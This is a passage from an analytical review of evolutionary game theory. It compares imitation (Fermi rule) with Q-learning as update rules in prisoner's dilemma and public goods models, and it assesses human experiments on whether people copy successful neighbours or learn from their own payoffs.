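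Memory probably affects the two rules differently because they use payoffs differently. For copiers, adding up ten rounds enlarges the payoff gaps. If payoffs stayed constant, each gap would grow 6.5-fold, equivalent to dividing the noise K by 6.5. For learners, the latest round makes up only about 15 per cent of the summed reward, so the Q-value update for the current action depends mostly on the results of earlier actions.

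### Learners among copiers

Players can also keep one rule throughout. In *Reinforcement learning explains various conditional cooperation* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a fixed share of the players on a square lattice used Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma, and the rest followed the Fermi rule. This mixed population cooperated more than a population of only copiers, but that could be because learners cooperate more than copiers. Mixing itself helps only if the mixed population also cooperates more than a population of only learners.

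Mixing has a clearer effect on how cooperation depends on the neighbours. Geng, Liu and colleagues found that a moderate share of learners produced conditional cooperation, in which a player is more likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours do. They also found a "moody" version, in which this response depends on whether the player itself cooperated last time. When all players learned or all players copied, cooperation instead rose and then fell as the number of cooperating neighbours increased.

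Copying can produce such a hump without anyone having a conditional strategy. Take a defector who earns 1.1 from each cooperating neighbour, and let each of those neighbours earn 2 in total. At K = 0.5, the chance that the defector switches to cooperation in one update is:

| Cooperating neighbours | Chance of picking one of them | Chance of copying it | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
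| 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When a defector has more cooperating neighbours, it is more likely to pick a cooperator to compare itself with, but its own payoff is also higher, so it has less reason to copy them. A pattern measured over the whole population is therefore weak evidence of the rule that any one player follows. The same is true of the conditional cooperation in the mixture, where some players copy.

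#### Mixtures without learning

A mixture of two rules can produce more cooperation than either rule alone, even if nobody learns. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors*, combined Fermi copiers with tit-for-tat players, who ignore payoffs. Cooperation was highest when the two groups were of comparable size. It fell when there were too many copiers, and approached one half when nearly everyone played tit-for-tat. Most of the increase came from moves made under the Fermi rule, as copiers responded to their tit-for-tat neighbours. If a mixture of learners and copiers has a best ratio, the variety of rules alone could therefore explain it.

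Q-learners benefit from tit-for-tat neighbours too, and here the gain does come from combining the two. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), learners with no tit-for-tat neighbour came to prefer defection in every state. Those with one started to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state. A tit-for-tat neighbour reliably returns cooperation, so a learner can discover the benefit of cooperating.

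Not every partner with a fixed rule has this effect. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) combines Q-learners with players who cooperate only if enough others do. When these conditional cooperators were few, the learners cooperated for the sake of later rewards and kept cooperation at a decent level. Once conditional cooperators made up more than about 40 per cent of the population, the learners' cooperation was no longer enough to meet the threshold. The learners then defected more as well, and cooperation eventually vanished. They had learned to cooperate in cooperative neighbourhoods and defect in others, so the outcome depended on which neighbourhoods they were in.

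#### Why copiers may be poor partners in public goods games

Fermi copiers respond to what a neighbour earns, regardless of how much its behaviour benefits them, so in a public goods game they could free-ride on learners. If contributions are scattered at random, as they roughly appear to be among the three-state learners, a contributor earns on average exactly 1 less than a withholding neighbour with one-group payoffs. With five-group payoffs, it earns 5 − 3r/5 less, or 2.6 less at r = 4. A copier next to a contributing learner would therefore tend to keep withholding, and the learner would get little in return for contributing.

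Exploration is another problem because a learner who withholds at random inside a cluster of cooperating copiers earns more than the players around it, at least for r below 8.33, and they may copy it. But learners can also reintroduce contributions after all the copiers have stopped contributing, and a group of learners who contribute steadily could start a new cluster. Whether learners help or hurt cooperation overall probably depends on r and on the share of learners. Testing this would require runs of the ordinary game that vary only that share.

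### Learning when to copy

Players can also use Q-learning to choose an update rule, which then determines their action. In *Effect of update rule transition triggered by Q-learning algorithm* (2023), players learn whether to update by imitation or by aspiration. Under an aspiration rule, a player is more likely to change strategy if its payoff falls below a level it regards as satisfactory. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a third strategy, extortion, which leaves a cooperating partner some of the gains from cooperation but takes the larger share.

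Cooperators survived on the lattice by alternating with extortioners in a chessboard pattern, not by forming clusters. The extortioners shielded them from defectors. More players had switched to the aspiration rule before this pattern settled. This makes sense because copying a neighbour would break the pattern, whereas an aspiration rule lets a player keep a strategy that none of its neighbours uses.

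Extortioners fill half of the chessboard, so the learned choice of rule may not be the only reason cooperators survive. Separating its effect from that of the extortioners would require testing populations that only imitate and populations that only follow aspirations, with extortioners in both.

Mangold and colleagues tested a version closer to ordinary copying. On a lattice with empty sites, their players learned whether to copy the highest earner nearby or move to an empty site. They could switch between cooperation and defection only by copying a neighbour. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector earned 1.4 from each cooperator.

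Cooperation disappeared at almost every density and rate of movement, though some survived when players moved slowly and about 59 per cent of the sites were occupied. Players who copied tended to form cooperative clusters, while those who moved were typically defectors, who then invaded the clusters. In the same study, cooperation survived among learners who chose directly between cooperating and defecting.

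Once the last cooperator is gone, these learners also cannot bring cooperation back at any exploration rate, because a random action only makes them copy or move.

Mangold and colleagues then added a third action, staying put and keeping the current strategy, and cooperation survived where it had previously disappeared. They describe the relationship between players who persisted and players who copied as symbiotic. Cooperation probably survived partly because a cooperator next to a successful defector no longer had to choose between copying the defector and leaving. Players could already learn and copy without the third action, so the improvement came from adding it.

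Other hybrids use learning to decide who takes part. In Zheng and colleagues' public goods model on higher-order networks, which link players in groups as well as pairs, players use Q-learning to decide whether to join the game, and those who join choose their actions by social learning. Such a model should be compared with one in which players only copy but can also stay out, because the option to leave can greatly lower the survival threshold even without Q-learning.

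### When reputation enters the reward

Some models with elaborate learning rules involve no copying. In the double Q-learning model of Xie and Szolnoki, each player learns only whether to contribute, and a fixed formula sets the amount. In each group, every contributor invests an amount equal to the number of contributors multiplied by the central player's share of the group's total reputation. If all five members contribute and have equal reputations, each invests one unit.

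This formula already weakens the dilemma. At r = 2, a player in the ordinary game gains 0.6 per group by withholding its contribution. Under the formula, it gains only 0.28 if everyone else contributes, because the others invest less when it withholds.

Reputation weakens the dilemma further. It ranges from 1 to 10, rises when a player contributes and falls when it withholds. The learner's reward is (1 − η) times its game payoff plus η times its reputation, where η is the weight on reputation. In the runs that Xie and Szolnoki analysed at r = 2, a player who always contributes ends up with a reputation of 10, and one who always withholds ends up at 1. If everyone else contributes, the long-run rewards per round are:

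| Weight on reputation (η) | Always contribute | Always withhold | Action the simulated learners valued more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | Withhold |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | Withhold |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | Contribute |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Contribute |

The rewards and the learners' average Q-values both switch from favouring withholding to favouring contributing between the same two weights. At η = 0, cooperation collapsed to the level that exploration alone produces. At η = 0.3, only a few players withheld. So the learners cooperated at r = 2 because contributing had become the more rewarding action. Measuring how much Q-learning itself adds to cooperation would require a population of copiers who compare payoffs that include reputation.

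Xie and Szolnoki compared double Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning under the same rewards. Giving reputation more weight raised cooperation under both. When reputation responded to players' actions, double Q-learning produced clearly more cooperation for r below 3, but the difference became negligible at high r. When reputation stayed fixed, ordinary Q-learning sometimes did slightly better. The second Q-table therefore helps under some conditions but does not explain the main rise in cooperation.

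*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of reputation more cleanly, because investments, partners and states do not depend on it. Self-regarding learners play a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, and their reward is a weighted average of game payoff and reputation, both scaled between 0 and 1. "Combined" refers to this mix of rewards, not a mix of learning and copying. Cooperation generally rose with the weight on reputation, and when reputation was the whole reward, defectors survived only in scattered spots.

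Adding reputation to the reward leaves the game payoffs unchanged, and Du and colleagues present it as a change to the learning signal rather than to the game. But the learners pursue the combined reward, and a small weight on reputation is enough to change which action is best for them. Suppose a defector earns 1.05 from each cooperator, as in most of their snapshots. Among four cooperators, defecting then raises the scaled payoff by only about 0.05. A player who always cooperates eventually has a scaled reputation of 1, compared with 0 for one who always defects. In the long run, cooperating therefore brings the higher reward once the weight on reputation reaches about 5 per cent.

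The benefit vanished when the learning rate was extremely small or the discount factor was close to 1. Du and colleagues argue that in the second case, distant expectations obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. Slow learning may also contribute, because with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, an estimate needs about 46,000 updates to come within 1 per cent of its final value even under constant conditions, and each run lasted 100,000 steps.

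Reputation also led these learners to form large clusters of cooperators, which ordinary Q-learners rarely do in public goods games. The clusters had more ragged borders than the clusters that copiers form. When reputation was given intermediate weight, small groups of defectors survived by exploiting the cooperators at the edges.

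## Whether people copy or learn in these games

Supporters of Q-learning argue that imitation models describe people badly. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues write that experiments often contradict the assumption that people copy successful neighbours, and they propose reinforcement learning as an alternative. Experiments do show that the Fermi rule alone describes people poorly and that people learn from their own payoffs. But the models researchers have fitted to this learning are mostly simpler than Q-learning, and the experiments end long before simulated Q-learners would settle.

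### What the 62 per cent measures

According to the review, imitation explains about 62 per cent of people's choices, and up to 38 per cent remain unexplained. Both figures come from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), which reports an experiment with 400 students. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16, each group on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice. In 15 groups everyone kept the same four neighbours, and in the other ten the positions changed every round. Each student chose one action for all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. Cooperating earned 0.30 euros against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. Defecting earned 0.10 euros more in either case.

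Traulsen and colleagues checked how often players in the fixed-neighbour groups did what the highest earner in their neighbourhood, possibly themselves, had done. At the start, 62 per cent of choices matched this rule. The share that did not match then shrank by about 4 per cent of its size each round, falling on the fitted curve from 38 per cent to about 16 per cent by the last choice. The figures in the review therefore describe only the beginning of the experiment.

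A choice can also fit the rule by chance, and with two actions a random choice does so half the time. If the 38 per cent of choices that did not fit were random, then about another 38 per cent were random choices that happened to fit, which leaves only 24 per cent as real imitation. Traulsen and colleagues include this correction in their model and estimate about 69 per cent imitation by the last choice.

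Even the later figure may be too high. Defecting always earned a student 0.40 euros more per round than cooperating, and the highest earner nearby was typically a defector, so a student who learned from their own payoffs to defect would fit the rule without copying anyone. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which reports a similar experiment on a 13 × 13 lattice, also suggests that people's actions can fit the rule without people following it. Over 70 per cent of actions fitted the rule, but simulated players who followed it ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the level that people reached.

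Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi curve. The more a neighbour with the other action had earned, the more likely students were to switch, as the Fermi rule assumes. The fitted noise K is about 0.83 euros, so a student would have about a 77 per cent chance of copying a neighbour who earned one euro more.

The Fermi rule predicts no change when all four neighbours do the same as the player, but defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. To reproduce this, players in a Fermi model would have to choose at random in about half of all updates, whereas the Fermi benchmark of Li and colleagues used a mutation probability of 0.01.

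### Networks that made no difference

If people copied successful neighbours, fixed neighbours could help cooperation by letting cooperators form clusters. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters and no significant difference in cooperation between fixed and changing neighbours. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both treatments and declined. When simulated players chose at random at the same high rate as the students, both treatments gave almost the same result, because clusters break up when players switch strategies so often.

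But this is weak evidence against the Fermi rule, because the incentives strongly discouraged cooperation. Each cooperating neighbour added 0.30 euros to a student's payoff, and cooperating cost the student 0.40 euros. This benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.75 matches a one-group public goods game at r = 2.14, far below the thresholds of 4.59 for Fermi copiers and 3.29 for three-state Q-learners. At that value, neither rule predicts lasting cooperation beyond what random choices produce.

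In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran a stronger test with 1,229 high-school students. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. A player earned 7 units when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing against a defector. Earlier simulations had predicted high cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the second network.

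Cooperation instead fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, and the decline was nearly identical in the two networks. The same students then played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. The comparison between fixed and changing neighbours is hard to interpret, because everyone had already played 51 rounds. The comparison between the two networks does not have this problem, and it counts against any model in which well-connected cooperators win over their neighbours by earning more.

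Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they responded less clearly and perhaps in the opposite direction. Geng, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern, called "moody" conditional cooperation, in mixtures of learners and copiers. The payoff differences shown on the screen did not predict what students did next. Some of the same researchers had already simulated players with this behaviour in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), and correctly predicted that the network would make no difference.

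### When people see what others earn

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the role of payoffs more directly by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on 4 × 4 lattices. Eighty players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions.

Cooperation fell from about 50 to 30 per cent in both treatments, but players who saw earnings responded more strongly to them. In the fitted model, players who earned 10 points less than their neighbours switched about 44 per cent of the time when earnings were visible and 35 per cent when they were hidden. Players who earned the same as their neighbours switched about 29 per cent of the time in both treatments. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that a rule based on payoff comparisons, such as the Fermi rule, is a plausible description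 of this behaviour, but concede that a large earnings gap might simply provoke an emotional reaction.

The claim that people ignore their neighbours' payoffs is too strong, even if the neighbours' actions matter more. Players showed moody conditional cooperation in both treatments, so that pattern cannot be used to tell whether they were comparing payoffs.

Cooperation was lower than expected here too. Grujić and Lenaerts had chosen payoffs that, according to an earlier proposal, would keep cooperation at 45 to 60 per cent when neighbours were fixed. Under the same conversion as before, their game corresponds to a one-group public goods game at r = 2.78, which is still below the threshold for three-state learners.

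### Learning from one's own payoffs

People can stop contributing without seeing anyone else's payoff. In repeated public goods experiments, contributions typically start near half of what players could give and then decline. One explanation is that people are willing to contribute if others do, and give less when others contribute less than they expected. Another is that many start out confused and gradually learn that contributing lowers their own income.

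*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared several behavioural rules when players had different amounts of information. A rule in which players try to raise their own income explained behaviour best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the researchers made the consequences of cooperating clearer, which is hard to explain if people match others' contributions out of fairness.

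Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested the idea on 237 published games with 17,940 participants. They reasoned that players learn faster when their own choice accounts for more of the variation in their payoff. If each contributed unit returns m to every member of a group of N, a player's influence is

(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m × (N − 1)].

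The numerator is the amount a player loses by contributing, and the last term is the most the other players can add. Contributions fell faster in games where influence was greater.

They also ran a "black box" experiment, in which people put virtual money into a box and saw what came back, without knowing that other players affected the return. With 43 per cent influence, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. With 11 or 12 per cent influence, contributions ended just above half, so on average players had learned nothing.

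In this report's groups of five, m is r/5, so influence is about 12 per cent at r = 3.29 and 6 per cent at r = 4. People who relied on their own payoffs would therefore learn to free-ride very slowly at the values of r where Q-learners and copiers differ most, so contributions could stay high for many rounds without any reciprocity. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people can still learn in groups of 12 or when m is 0.8, so low influence seems to slow learning rather than prevent it.

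The same difficulty appears when contributing pays. In ten games where m was above 1, players began by contributing about 66 per cent on average, and contributions changed only slowly. Fewer than 60 per cent of the benchmark Q-learners contributed at r = 6, so they are more like people than they first appear. But people had only a few rounds to learn, whereas the Q-learners may have had thousands.

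Other people's payoffs also matter in these games. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally fell faster when players saw what their groupmates earned, and that influence mattered less in that case. Within one group, those who contribute less always earn more, so players who compare payoffs quickly learn to free-ride. People seem to use both their own payoffs and their groupmates' when they can see them, and in a single group both lead them to contribute less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about players' own payoffs from information about others' decisions, and also favour self-interested learning as the explanation.

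### Which kind of learning

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West favour a form of directional learning. If a player raises their contribution and earns more, they raise it again, and if they earn less, they lower it. The rule needs no table of states and gives no weight to future rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) used the Bush–Mosteller model instead. Each player has a probability of cooperating and a fixed aspiration level. A payoff above that level makes the player more likely to repeat the last action, and a payoff below it makes the player less likely to. The further the payoff is from the aspiration level, the larger the change.

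In their prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, averaged over four neighbours. Take one of their settings, with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.4. A player who starts with a probability of 0.5 then has the following intended probability of cooperating after one round:

| Cooperating neighbours | If the player cooperated | If the player defected |
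|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

In the reinforcement learning model, a player who earns a good payoff becomes more likely to repeat the action that earned it. Both cooperating and defecting pay well among cooperators, so a player surrounded by them tends to repeat whichever action it just took. The model produces moody conditional cooperation within 25 rounds, although its players never see what their neighbours do. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that the model also approximately explains when fixed networks raise human cooperation and when they do not.

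Ku and colleagues note that their Q-learners' behaviour matches the conditional cooperation seen in people. A much simpler learner also produces this pattern, so the match is weak evidence that people use Q-learning in particular.

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, fitted competing models to 4,000 human decisions. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game for 20 rounds each. The models included conditional cooperation, moody conditional cooperation, the Bush–Mosteller model and the Roth–Erev model, in which each action has a score that rises with the payoffs it brings. The last two, both learning models, fitted the decisions about as well as moody conditional cooperation. In the public goods game, moody conditional cooperation fitted best with fixed partners, and the learning models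 fitted better with changing partners.

Directional learning fitted worst, contrary to the 2015 result. Horita and colleagues attributed such disagreements largely to statistical method. The Bush–Mosteller fits also conflict with the earlier simulations by Ezaki and colleagues. The fitted aspiration levels were below the lowest possible payoff, so any outcome satisfied a player. In the simulations, conditional cooperation mostly vanished when aspiration levels were that low. "Reinforcement learning" therefore covers several explanations that differ on which outcomes satisfy people.

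*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) comes closer to Q-learning. It analyses 50,390 public goods decisions by 2,938 people and infers what rewards would make a person's choices look like those of a Q-learner. The method allows people to switch between a cooperative and a defecting "intention", each with its own rewards.

About 21 per cent of participants were "Switchers", who changed intention in nearly half of all rounds. Hausladen and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not explain such sharp reversals. Adding the second intention improved predictions on held-out data but worsened the BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, so the evidence for two intentions is mixed. Because the method infers the rewards from the choices, a good fit does not show that people update Q-values from the money they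 earn.

### Tens of rounds against millions

These experiments lasted 7 to 59 rounds per treatment. Simulated Q-learners may run for two million rounds and simulated copiers for 100,000 steps, so the experiments are too short to test the long-run thresholds of either rule.

Players using the usual Q-learning settings would have almost no time to learn in an experiment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an estimate updated every round for 25 rounds moves about 22 per cent of the way to its final value, even if the neighbours never change. With ε = 0.01, about seven players in eight would never try their lower-ranked action in those rounds. People explore far more, at least early on. In the data of Hausladen and colleagues, Switchers made up 41 per cent of participants in 7-round games and none in 30-round games, though these were separate experiments with different people.

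A high learning rate α and frequent exploration would bring Q-learners closer to human speed, but both also tend to undermine cooperation. A Q-learner that adapts within 25 rounds may therefore not cooperate at r = 3.3.

People might instead arrive with habits learned over years, in which case the long simulations would model life before the experiment. But the experiment would then mostly reveal those habits, which other learning processes could have produced. Habits can also change. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people first used naive learning rules and later replaced them with better adapted ones. In the long run, those who could see their own payoffs cooperated less.

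The human data support the Fermi rule's assumption that people respond to payoff gaps they can see, but not its assumption that they change only by copying. The data also support learning from one's own rewards, though they don't favor Q-learning over simpler kinds of learning. None of these studies fits both the Fermi rule and Q-learning to the same choices, so they don't show which describes people better.
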